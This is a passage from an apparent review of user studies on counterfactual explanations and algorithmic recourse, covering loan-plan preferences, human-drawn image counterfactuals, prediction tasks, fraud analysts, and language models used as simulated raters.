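Weights cannot express an absolute limit, such as an applicant's need for the full $15,000. Choudhury and colleagues looked for such limits in the second interview by gradually making a participant's preferred plan harder. A plan might first require raising monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500, then to $6,000, then to $6,500, while the alternative, borrowing $9,000 instead of $10,000, stayed the same. The interviewer continued until the participant switched to the alternative or rejected both.

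One participant would not consider any plan that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out income rises of more than 20%, which would have meant finding a new job. Switching from one plan to the other is weaker evidence of limits than the team suggests, because someone with no limits would also switch once the growing change became harder than the fixed alternative. Only a participant who rejects both plans has clearly reached a limit.

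Participants did not prefer round numbers, such as an income of $5,500 instead of $5,257.29. They chose the rounded version 50.64% of the time and the precise one 49.26%. The team had also expected round numbers to appeal because they are easier to take in, but participants who chose a rounded figure usually did so because they thought the change was easier or more beneficial.

From these results, the team built a two-stage model of how people choose. A person first discards any plan that includes a change beyond her limit for that feature, then takes the remaining plan with the lowest distance according to her own weights. The reported accuracy of 84.37% comes from only 32 predictions, 27 of them correct, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 68% and 93%. The team acknowledges that the model was also tested on the same people whose behaviour inspired it. The claimed improvement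 of 34% over proximity comes from comparing this accuracy with the result of the pilot, which involved different people and different pairs.

Those 32 cases also test only the second stage, because the team included a case only if both plans were within the participant's limits. The excluded cases may be more informative. In the other 337 of the 369 scenarios in this part of the study, participants found at most one of the two plans acceptable, so limits settled most of the choices before weights could matter.

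This also casts some doubt on what the forced choices mean. A participant had to pick one of two plans even if she would never carry out either. Some people in the pilot said they had chosen an option only because the other was unacceptable. The 80.2% figure therefore shows which plan people disliked less, but not how many would have followed it.

Other user studies that Budde and colleagues review also suggest that limits on changes matter more than finer preferences. Koh and colleagues found in 2024 that participants were less frustrated when they could forbid certain changes or set a range for them. Asking people to assign priorities to features made the task more mentally demanding. In a 2025 study by Uth and colleagues, people were more satisfied when they could state their preferences, but following those preferences did not consistently improve their reactions. A lender that optimised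 for satisfaction might therefore ask about preferences but largely ignore the answers.

### What personal limits cost

Respecting people's limits leaves fewer ways to reverse a decision. Budde and colleagues measured the loss with simulated preferences, using artificial loan records modelled on German credit data. Applicants could change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration, but the team randomly made some of these off limits for each applicant. They then looked for recourse in two ways, counting a counterfactual as plausible if its values were at least as likely in the data as the applicant's original values. An exhaustive search used the exact equations that had generated the records and ruled out implausible recommendations. A neural network was much faster, but it only penalised implausible recommendations rather than ruling them out.

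| Features the applicant can change | Exhaustive search: valid | Neural network: valid | Neural network: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The exhaustive search failed for almost four in five applicants when only one feature was available. The neural network still found a valid change for most of them, but the change usually involved an unlikely combination of values. On real credit records, where the true equations are unknown, random limits lowered the network's validity from 88% to 75%.

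The average distance of the valid recommendations hardly reflects this loss. For the exhaustive search, the average rose only from 0.057 to 0.077 as the number of available features fell from four to one, although many more applicants got no advice.

Respecting preferences worsened the results less than respecting absolute limits did. When simulated applicants ranked all four features but ruled none out, the exhaustive search found valid recourse as often as before. It recommended changing an applicant's least preferred feature in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on how steeply the penalty for changing a feature rose down the ranking, compared with 61% when it ignored the rankings. The network made such recommendations in 3% to 4% of cases, down from 85%, but the share of its recommendations that were plausible fell from 89% to between 53% and 63%. Budde and colleagues warn that a system that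 collects only rankings may recommend changing the lowest-ranked feature to someone who cannot change it.

A further simulation examined fairness. The team allowed each applicant to change only two features and assigned them one of two profiles, which affected which features those were likely to be. Applicants with the privileged profile were more likely to be able to change their income and savings, while the others were more likely to be able to change the loan's size and duration. The team then labelled applicants as white or non-white at random, so race was unrelated to anything else in the data, and gave the privileged profile to 90% of white applicants but only 5% of non-white applicants. Gaps in recourse cost and plausibility appeared between the racial groups, and non-white women fared especially badly because women already had higher recourse costs.

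Budde and colleagues argue that personal limits reveal this unfairness rather than create it. That seems right, because a calculation that ignored the limits would count every applicant as having an easy route to approval, including those who could not take it. The size of the gaps is less certain, because it depends on profiles that the researchers invented. No study has yet measured how real limits differ between groups of applicants and how those differences affect their recourse.

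### When the algorithm does not know what matters

A lender can take account of a limit only if the applicant mentions it and the algorithm can represent it. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested what happens when an important circumstance is missing. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student's résumé showed zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course would add one star. The counsellor could recommend up to four courses over three semesters. The student was short of money and at risk of eviction, so they had to reapply as soon as possible and succeed on the second attempt. Participants earned a larger bonus if the student succeeded sooner.

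The participants did not know the formula that decided which résumés passed. In the first experiment, they saw one of two kinds of explanation for the rejection. One was the nearest résumé that would have succeeded, which therefore had the best possible proximity score. The other was a set of reason codes, which list the features that matter most to a decision in order of importance. Lenders already use such lists in credit scoring. A bank might tell the loan applicant that her income and the size of the loan mattered most, and leave her to decide what to do about them.

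The algorithm that produced the explanations knew nothing about the course timetable. In half of the tasks, a participant who followed the counterfactual exactly could finish the courses in two semesters. In the other half, the same advice took three semesters, although another successful plan took two. Later experiments compared reason codes with a feature attribution, which showed the importance of each skill as a bar, and with a pair of counterfactuals. About 100 people took part in each experiment, and each person used both kinds of explanation. In every cell of the table, the result for reason codes comes second:

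| Compared with reason codes | Applications accepted | Semesters when the timetable fitted | Semesters when it conflicted | Participants' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% v. 77.2% | 2.00 v. 2.08 | 2.90 v. 2.47 | 74% v. 26% |
| Feature attribution | 81.0% v. 79.2% | 2.09 v. 2.06 | 2.62 v. 2.52 | 76% v. 24% |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% v. 72.3% | 2.00 v. 2.01 | 2.95 v. 2.36 | 75% v. 25% |

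A single counterfactual did not significantly raise the number of successful applications. It saved a little time when the timetable fitted but added much more when it conflicted. Successful plans in that condition took an average of 2.90 semesters, from a possible range of 2 to 3, so nearly all of them took the full three. Most participants had followed the advice. With reason codes, more of them weighed a skill's importance against the course date and looked for a quicker combination.

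Two counterfactuals were better than one in some respects, and they produced clearly more successful applications than reason codes did. The third experiment also included timetables in which one suggestion took two semesters and the other took three. Participants usually picked the quicker one, and they averaged 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for reason codes. When both suggestions were slow, however, many people felt they had to follow one of them anyway, so offering several options helps only if at least one suits the person.

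The researchers designed the timetables to create this conflict, so the experiments show that the nearest counterfactual can mislead people, but not how often it would. Upadhyay and colleagues consider the conflicting timetable more realistic, because no algorithm can know everything that matters to an applicant. The participants were also advising invented students, and a real student facing eviction might have paid more attention to the dates. The study provides no evidence of a Goodhart effect, because it did not compare nearer counterfactuals with more distant ones. The distance measure was a poor proxy from the start because it left out time.

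About three quarters of participants preferred the single counterfactual to reason codes, even though it had led to slower plans whenever the timetable conflicted. They liked its exact numbers and found that it made choosing courses easier. Many of those who preferred reason codes mentioned timing or the freedom to make their own plan. Participants stated these preferences while looking at a rejected résumé and both kinds of explanation, but no timetable.

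## Experiments on what people produce, learn and decide

Ratings and choices show what people think of an explanation. Researchers have also studied behaviour in experiments on the counterfactuals people produce themselves and on how well people learn, predict and decide with the explanations they receive.

### What people draw when they correct an image

Delaney and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits and picked 50 images it had mislabelled. They showed these to 42 computer science students, along with the right and wrong labels. The students drew or erased parts of an image, such as a 5 labelled as a 3, to help the network label it correctly. The researchers also told half the students to make the smallest changes possible.

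The team then ran four algorithms on the same images. Three try to keep the change small: Wachter and colleagues' method, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, and CEM, which uses an autoencoder to stay close to the data. The fourth, Revise, searches inside a generative model. The team averaged all the students' versions of each image to get one human counterfactual per image.

People changed the images more than the first three algorithms did. Revise made larger changes than people did as measured by L1 distance, and about equally large ones as measured by a distance based on squared differences. The students who tried to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but larger ones than the minimal-edit algorithms. Averaging cannot have created this gap, because an average image is never further from the original than the individual versions are on average.

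People's versions also resembled ordinary examples of the right digit more closely, though not on every score:

| Source of counterfactual | Network's confidence in the right label | IM1 (lower is better) | Outlier score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Prototype method | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 |
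| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 |

The confidence column averages repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. The outlier score is higher for images in a crowded part of the data. People's versions have a large lead only on confidence. On another measure, which compares how the network processes two images, people's versions were the most similar to typical members of the class. Averaging may have helped, since it smooths away individual quirks.

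The students' drawings led on confidence partly because the students had less information than the minimal-edit method. The method checks the network's output throughout its search and can stop once the label flips, when confidence is still low. The students' tool let them draw, erase and reset, but as described it did not show whether the label had changed. A student who wanted to be sure of success had to draw an unmistakable 5, and even those trying to make the smallest change could not find out how small it could be.

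In a pilot study with 30 misclassified doodles, five people produced much the same pattern. For example, people added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had misclassified as a mushroom. The algorithms changed a few pixels in ways nobody would notice, and Revise often found no counterfactual.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals based on typical examples, but their study only shows what people produce. No participant received a counterfactual or chose between two, and the counterfactuals people want to be given could easily differ from the ones they produce. Someone who asks why the network misread a 5 already knows what a good 5 looks like, and might learn more from seeing the one stroke that caused the error.

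The task also favoured typical examples. Every image really belonged to the class that the students were moving it towards, so making it more typical repaired it. But moving a rejected loan application towards that of a typical borrower could mean recommending far more than the applicant needs to do.

The study is strong evidence against minimal edits that people can't see, whatever the reader's goal, but it doesn't show how large a visible edit should be. Researchers could test this by showing both kinds of counterfactual to new participants and comparing who better predicts the network's next mistakes.

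### A game in which the nearest counterfactuals worked better

The strongest evidence for proximity comes from a computer game. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, asked people to imagine they were zookeepers feeding a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose up to six leaves of each of five plants. The pack grew on a good diet and shrank on a bad one. The ten best players earned a bonus.

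The players did not know what determined the pack's growth. More leaves of plant 2 made the pack grow faster, but only if the diet also included one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. After every second round, the players saw their last two choices, the results and, for each choice, a counterfactual that would have led to a better result.

One group received the nearest counterfactual, and the other received counterfactuals restricted to combinations in the model's training data, a simple way to enforce computational plausibility. Kuhl and colleagues expected the second group to do better because examples from the data might help players understand that data accurately. They recruited 100 people and excluded 26 under preset rules, for example for answering too fast or failing attention checks. That left 40 players with the nearest counterfactuals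 and 34 with the plausible ones.

The result was the opposite of the prediction. The groups did about equally well at first, but by the end the players with the nearest counterfactuals had larger packs. The difference was 0.693 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.101 in round 12. The average difference over all rounds was not significant (p = 0.112).

The paper describes its follow-up tests as corrected for multiple comparisons. However, it seems to have printed the test statistics for the two rounds in the wrong order, and if so, the p-value for round 11 (0.012) matches an uncorrected test. Correcting for twelve rounds would raise it to about 0.14, but the difference in the last round would still be significant.

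The players' own reports showed no such advantage:

| Measure | Nearest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback helped to increase the pack | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Could make use of the feedback | 3.78 | 3.61 |
| Feedback would help other people | 3.75 | 3.65 |
| Matches when naming relevant plants (2.5 by chance) | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| Matches when naming irrelevant plants (2.5 by chance) | 3.13 | 3.18 |

None of these differences is significant, but only the group with plausible counterfactuals did better than chance at naming the relevant plants. Although the other group fed the aliens better, it was no better at naming these plants.

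Pack size is an uncertain measure of understanding, because a player could do well by copying the suggested diet into the next round. Each round also multiplies the pack by a factor between 0 and 2, so the final size reflects all the earlier choices, and a small difference in skill can grow into a large difference in pack size. Pack size does measure success at the task, though, which is what someone using a counterfactual as advice wants.

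Kuhl and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. A small change may seem more plausible to people, because they judge an imagined alternative partly by its similarity to what happened. A small change may also make players feel that they only just missed a better result, which is a strong motive to improve. Larger changes may also be harder to take in. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

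A simpler explanation may lie in how the team built the data. They started with a set in which every combination of plants appeared equally often, then drew a random sample so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. Combinations missing from the sample were therefore just as realistic as those in it. Restricting the search to the sample gave players no information about the aliens' world, but it could add changes that made no difference.

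For example, suppose a player feeds the aliens three leaves of plant 2, five of plant 4 and none of plant 5. The nearest counterfactual might cut plant 4 to two leaves, which would show the player that five was too many. If that combination is missing from the sample, the plausible counterfactual might also change plants 1 and 3, and the player can't tell which change mattered.

The training data could be more useful in a familiar domain, because it can rule out impossible combinations such as a 22-year-old with eight years in the same job. Kuhl and colleagues point out that in their game, unlike in most real decisions, every change was possible and none affected the others.

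The smallest change in the game was one leaf, which any player could see, whereas the smallest changes in the image study were invisible. This helps explain why the two results differ. Small changes seem to work best when the features are few and easy to count, and when the person is trying to improve a result by trial and error. In the car-loan study by Tominaga and colleagues, people were more willing to carry out closer plans, which also supports proximity as a guide to action. But in the internship experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues, the nearest résumé led people into slower plans because the distance measure did not include time.

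The game also provides some evidence about Goodhart effects. One group received counterfactuals from an unrestricted search for a short distance, and the other received them from a restricted search. If optimising proximity harder had weakened its link to performance enough to make players perform worse, the first group should have done worse, but it did better. However, two levels of optimisation are too few to show whether performance peaks and then falls. A drop might also appear only with many more features, where a search has more room to find meaningless changes.

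### Predicting what a drink-driving app will decide

People can also show that they understand a model by predicting what it will do next. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested this with an app that estimates whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses the person's sex, weight, number of drinks, drinking time, and whether their stomach is full or empty.

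The 127 participants first judged 40 cases. After each one, they saw the app's answer with one of three kinds of text. These were a counterfactual (for example, that John, who drank 4 units, would have been under the limit with 3), a causal explanation (that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units) and a plain description (that John was over the limit). Participants then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

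| Text | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Plain description | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals led to significantly better predictions than plain descriptions, but only by about two correct answers in every 40. The difference between counterfactuals and causal explanations was not significant. Half of the cases were over the limit, so always giving the same answer would have been right half the time.

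People who read causal explanations rated their satisfaction lowest, even though they predicted slightly better than people who read a plain description with no explanation. Warren and colleagues suggest that a causal sentence only repeats a value the reader has already seen, while a counterfactual adds a new one. A designer who relied on satisfaction would rank the plain description above the causal explanation, although the predictions don't support that ranking.

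Other experiments have found no gain in prediction. Warren and colleagues describe a study by van der Waa and colleagues in which people used a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. Those who saw contrastive rules felt they understood the app better, but they were no better at predicting its advice than people without explanations. They also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

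Every counterfactual in the drink-driving study changed exactly one feature by roughly the smallest step that worked, so the study does not test proximity or sparsity. It did find a difference that neither score measures: people predicted more accurately when asked about a categorical feature (sex or stomach) than a continuous one (drinks, weight or time). Their accuracy improved between the first and second set of cases for the categorical features but not for the continuous ones.

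Warren and colleagues think that the number of possible values a feature has affects accuracy more than the type of feature does. Sex and stomach fullness each had two values in the test materials, while weight had 36 and drinking time had 60. Accuracy was lower for the features with more values.

This conflicts with the usual proximity formula, which counts any change to a categorical feature as 1. If the number of drinks in the data has a range of 8, one drink fewer adds 1/8, or 0.125, to the distance, while a full stomach instead of an empty one adds 1. A search for the shortest distance would choose the change in drinks whenever either change alone would work, although people found stomach fullness easier to learn about.

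People improved on categorical features by about the same amount whichever text they read, including the plain description, so it does not follow that a counterfactual about the stomach would teach them more. They may simply find features with two values easier to learn from experience. Warren and colleagues nevertheless recommend that algorithms favour categorical features when the outcomes are equivalent, and Warren, Smyth and Keane present a method that does so in *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*. That advice may suit understanding better than recourse, since a categorical feature such as sex is harder to change than the amount a person drinks.

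A doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), reports two further experiments, with 136 and 211 people. Their results support the findings that counterfactuals help slightly more than causal explanations and that people understand categorical features more readily. In two other experiments in the thesis, with 213 and 313 people, participants generally preferred simple explanations, but this preference depended on how probable the explanation was and whether it concerned causes or effects. This gives some support for using sparsity as a guide to what people prefer, though not for every explanation.

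### When the test task gives the wrong answer

Predicting a model's output is still an artificial task, because a doctor or a loan officer usually wants to make a good decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results from this task match those from a real one. They did not use counterfactuals, but their results are relevant to any study that measures user value indirectly.

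Both of their main experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a certain level. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant who received explanations saw both kinds.

In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 had the recommendation alone, and 18 had no help.

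| Result | Predicting the AI | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred ingredient lists | 38% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed when the task changed. A designer who ran only the first experiment would have chosen to show similar meals, while one who asked only for preferences in the second would have chosen ingredient lists. In the second experiment, people judged the meals themselves. They trusted and preferred ingredient lists, but were far more likely to catch the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals.

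Across all the meals, the two kinds of explanation led to about the same accuracy, because ingredient lists did slightly better when the AI was right (81% against 78%). Which kind is better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its errors are. Either kind raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, no higher than the AI's own 75%. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

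They attribute the reversal to mental effort. Someone predicting what the AI will do must study the explanation, and may prefer the one that takes less work. Someone judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and an ingredient list may look credible enough to encourage this. In a third study, 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that even observing people closely can change the result.

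The drink-driving study measured prediction, so its small gain for counterfactuals might not carry over to people deciding whether to drive. The alien game is closer to a real decision because players acted on the advice and saw the results, but the stakes were low and the world was invented.

### Fraud analysts under realistic conditions

An experiment that simplifies the job can give misleading results even when the participants are professionals doing their usual work. Jesus and colleagues (2021) had three fraud analysts review credit card payments for an online shop, and concluded that explanations of the model's risk score made their decisions more accurate. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with the same analysts and feature attribution methods, but made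 the task more like the real job.

In the earlier experiment, half of the payments were fraudulent. The new one used the actual rate of 15%. Analysts could now pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The team also replaced accuracy with a measure of money lost:

$$\text{regret}=1-\frac{\text{revenue realised}}{\text{revenue possible}}$$

Revenue here includes a customer's expected future purchases. The team set the cost of blocking an honest order at 0.8 times its price, to reflect the risk of losing the sale and the customer. They set the cost of approving a fraudulent order at three times its price, whereas accuracy counts the two mistakes equally.

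The analysts reviewed 500 payments under each of seven conditions. Two were controls, in which the explanation listed random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

| What analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Seconds per decision | Passed to a senior colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
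| Score and TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME explanation | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| Score and random explanation | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

The risk score made the analysts much faster and more accurate, but did not clearly reduce losses. It mainly helped them block fewer honest orders. They caught about as much fraud as before, and missing a fraud costs more than blocking an honest order. Accuracy was therefore a poor proxy for what the shop wanted, even though it was measured on professionals making real judgements.

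Adding explanations to the score improved neither regret nor accuracy, and two of the three methods slowed the analysts by 14 to 16 seconds per decision. But analysts were more confident and more satisfied with the information when they had real explanations than when they had the score alone. They could tell real explanations from random ones and rated the random ones much lower, yet their decisions were about equally good with either. Participants in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also gained confidence without a clear gain in accuracy.

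The study had only three analysts, although they were everyone who did this job for the shop. They always saw the real explanations before the random ones, so practice may have hidden some differences. The absence of a measurable benefit does not prove that there was none. Because the team changed several things at once, it is also unclear which change overturned the earlier conclusion. The new measure alone can't explain it, since accuracy did not improve either.

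These explanations were feature attributions, so the result doesn't show that counterfactuals would fail at the same task. It does suggest how a test of counterfactuals could mislead. For example, a bank might find that applicants who receive nearer counterfactuals get approved more often, but overlook that more of them later default.

### How much accuracy an explanation needs

Few experiments have set an automated score to chosen levels and measured the effect on people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied correctness in this way. Correctness is how well an explanation matches the real reasons for a model's output. It is hard to measure in a real model because nobody knows those reasons, so the researchers invented both the data and the decisions.

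Each of their 200 participants saw wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A line belonged to class A if one short stretch contained a peak and to class B if it contained a valley. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the explanation, a coloured band, to find the right stretch. The team shifted the band to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch, but kept its appearance otherwise the same. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

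| Correctness | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern | Felt they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | not given |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct, but the difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully further between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold below which more errors in the explanation do no extra harm.

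A simpler reading is that people at 70% correctness were already close to guessing, so their performance could not fall much further. The two earlier drops, of 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points, are similar in size, which is consistent with understanding declining steadily until people were guessing. Under either reading, a developer who raised correctness from 55% to 70% would report a much better score but hardly benefit users.

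Even with fully correct explanations, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers, and many others did little better than chance. Some may have looked only at the coloured band and ignored the line beneath it. Of the 23 who predicted well, 11 could not name the right pattern afterwards. Similarly, in the alien game, the more successful players were no better at naming the plants that mattered. Predicting answers and stating the rule are both reasonable measures of understanding, but they do not always agree.

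People's ratings of the explanations were least informative about how well they predicted when the explanations were flawed. With fully correct explanations, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict somewhat better (correlations of 0.28 to 0.43). With less correct explanations, most of the correlations were close to zero. User ratings may therefore fail to reveal that an explanation is misleading.

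The researchers set correctness directly instead of optimising for it, so the experiment tests how good the proxy is, not whether optimisation makes it worse. Baer and colleagues propose using the same design for sparsity and for counterfactuals. For proximity, researchers could give each group valid counterfactuals at a different distance from the original, while keeping the number of changed features the same. That would show whether every reduction in distance helps people or whether reductions stop helping beyond some point.

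## Tests of replacement measures and simulated users

If distance is a poor guide to effort, a developer could instead minimise an estimate of effort, or search for the counterfactual that a simulated user rates most highly. The new score would have to match people's judgements better than distance does, and continue to match them when an algorithm optimises it. Researchers have mostly tested the first requirement.

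### Cost functions built from comparisons

Most recourse algorithms take a cost function as given. In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody had seriously benchmarked these functions from both a computational and a human perspective. They propose four metrics that test whether popular cost functions meet the minimal requirements for a meaningful distance. In their experiments, the best methods used the Bradley-Terry model, which infers from pairwise choices how hard each feature is to change. These methods did best only when language models, standing in for human labellers, supplied large numbers of comparisons.

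The likely reason is the number of comparisons required. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024) proposed surveying users to collect them. The five features in the loan study by Choudhury and colleagues form only 10 pairs, and each participant made 25 choices. A credit dataset in *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, has 20 features, which form 190 pairs. Few applicants would answer that many questions, but a language model can answer them at little expense.

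However, its answers are guesses about a typical applicant. Choudhury and colleagues found that shared weights predicted people's choices much less well than personal ones. More labels make the estimate for a typical applicant more precise, but the bank still can't learn from them that a particular applicant is one term short of a degree. A function could also meet minimal requirements, such as always rating a larger rise in income as harder than a smaller one, and still rate a new degree as easier than a smaller loan.

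A better cost function can also suffer from a Goodhart effect, because the search then minimises that function instead of distance. If the language models underestimate how long it takes to improve a credit score, the search will tend to recommend improving it to many applicants. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* tested its two-stage choice model only on pairs of plans that no search had optimised for that model, so the model carries the same risk.

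*Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) comes closer to testing the effect of optimisation. Its algorithm, COLS, has no access to a person's cost function, so it samples many possible ones and optimises its recommendations for them. Annotators received the profiles and preferences of 100 simulated users and, putting themselves in each user's place, compared COLS with the strongest rival method. They preferred COLS in 57% of cases and the rival in 25%, and had no preference in the rest. They considered 60% of COLS's recommendations reasonable, compared with 33% of the rival's.

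Optimising a simulated cost therefore produced advice that people preferred in this setting. But the researchers assigned the annotators their preferences, so the test doesn't show whether real users have similar ones. It also compares two different algorithms, not weaker and stronger versions of the same search.

### Predicting people's ratings

In 2024, Domnich and colleagues tested whether language models could predict how people had rated their 30 scenarios. They averaged 196 people's ratings for each of the eight qualities and sorted the averages into low, medium and high, which gave 240 items to predict. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4, the best model without special training, reached 63%, and two Llama models reached 85% after training on part of the data.

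The 85% is flattering, because the trained models had already seen the test scenarios with ratings for other qualities. These ratings were correlated, so a model could partly infer one from another. On six scenarios that were entirely new to it, the best trained model reached 81%. Its accuracy varied widely between qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 50% | 88% |
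| Completeness | 33% | 75% |
| Feasibility | 54% | 67% |
| Trust | 50% | 50% |

The model was worst at predicting feasibility and trust, the two ratings with the largest weights in the team's later regression of satisfaction. Domnich and colleagues explain that it is often unclear whether a change of category, such as a new occupation, is achievable or would bring the desired outcome. The language models used to judge iFlip's edits also differed in their judgements of feasibility. The trained model may have predicted satisfaction by detecting obviously bad advice, such as a change of age, but this would not help it choose between two sensible plans.

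The team also trained models to imitate individual participants. Accuracy was 87% to 90% for three of them but only 66% for the fourth. Much stronger language models now exist, so these figures don't show what current ones can do. A new test would need newer models and more scenarios, because six are too few to establish how well any model predicts ratings.

### Language models in place of participants

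Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley tested simulated users more broadly in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (November 2026). They adapted five experiments with people and ran them on 14 multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. They compared rankings instead of raw scores because a developer mainly needs to know which explanation works best. A rank correlation of 1 means that a model ranked the explanations in the same order as people did, and −1 means the reverse order.

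| Task | Comparison | Average correlation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to see a film | Six explanations of a recommendation | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Learning a rule | Counterfactuals, causal explanations, no explanation | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Predicting someone's income | Similar cases, feature attributions, no AI advice | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Improving a diabetes classifier | Information about the data, the classifier or both | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
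| Accepting advice on a loan | Plans at different distances | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

The overall average of 0.65 is encouraging, but three of the tasks had only three options, and a random order of three gives a positive correlation half the time. The rule-learning result is clearly better than chance, because eight of the 14 models matched the human order exactly, and only about two would be expected to match by guessing. But language models resemble one another, so eight matches are weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be.

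The order of the explanation types in the human results is also uncertain. The rule-learning task comes from the drink-driving experiment by Warren and colleagues, which found no significant difference between counterfactuals and causal explanations. Kenny and colleagues treat that order as fixed, so their margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the human results. They also replaced the alcohol rule with an invented one, because the models might have known the real formula. In the new version, the counterfactuals gave the models five extra labelled cases, which could have helped them even if they learned nothing from the contrast within each pair.

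The loan task is the most relevant to counterfactuals, but it is the weakest test of a simulated user. The original materials from the car-loan study by Tominaga and colleagues were unavailable, so the team generated 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants in German credit data, and no people rated them. The correlation shows only how consistently a model reported greater willingness to carry out plans with a shorter L1 distance. A program that simply calculated the distance would score 1, although simulated users are meant to reduce reliance on measures like distance. In the original study, people's willingness fell with distance and then levelled off, so a model that imitated people accurately would not necessarily score 1.

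The team also compared the models' reasons for their ratings with 13 comments from the original participants. Like people, the models usually gave higher willingness ratings when they described a plan as easy to carry out and lower ones when they said it took too much effort. People had also doubted explanations that demanded almost no change. Twelve of the 14 models showed the same tendency, but it was reliable in only four. Tests with simulated users might therefore miss cases where people would find a very close counterfactual unconvincing.

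The diabetes task produced the clearest failures. In the original experiment, 70 healthcare professionals edited a classifier's training data, and those who saw information about both it and the data improved the classifier most. When two recent Claude models did the task, the ranking of the conditions was closer to the reverse. In an audit of 420 responses, 21% contradicted the numbers or rules that the model had received, but these errors didn't explain which attempts succeeded. The team left a further task, sorting biographies by profession, out of the main results because it was so easy for the models that explanations had little room to help.

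Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, at 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the later GPT-5.5. Kenny and colleagues suggest collecting about 100 responses as a starting point, because samples of that size preserved 93.4% of the comparisons found in a model's full results. That figure measures a model's consistency with itself, not its agreement with people.

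### When the ranking holds

Kenny and colleagues explain why a model can rank explanations correctly even if its ratings are too high or too low. They write the model's average rating of an explanation $e$ as

$$\mu_M(e)=\mu_H(e)+\varepsilon(e)$$

where $\mu_H(e)$ is people's average rating and $\varepsilon(e)$ is the model's error. The model is certain to put two explanations in the right order if

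$$|\varepsilon(e_1)-\varepsilon(e_2)|<|\mu_H(e_1)-\mu_H(e_2)|$$

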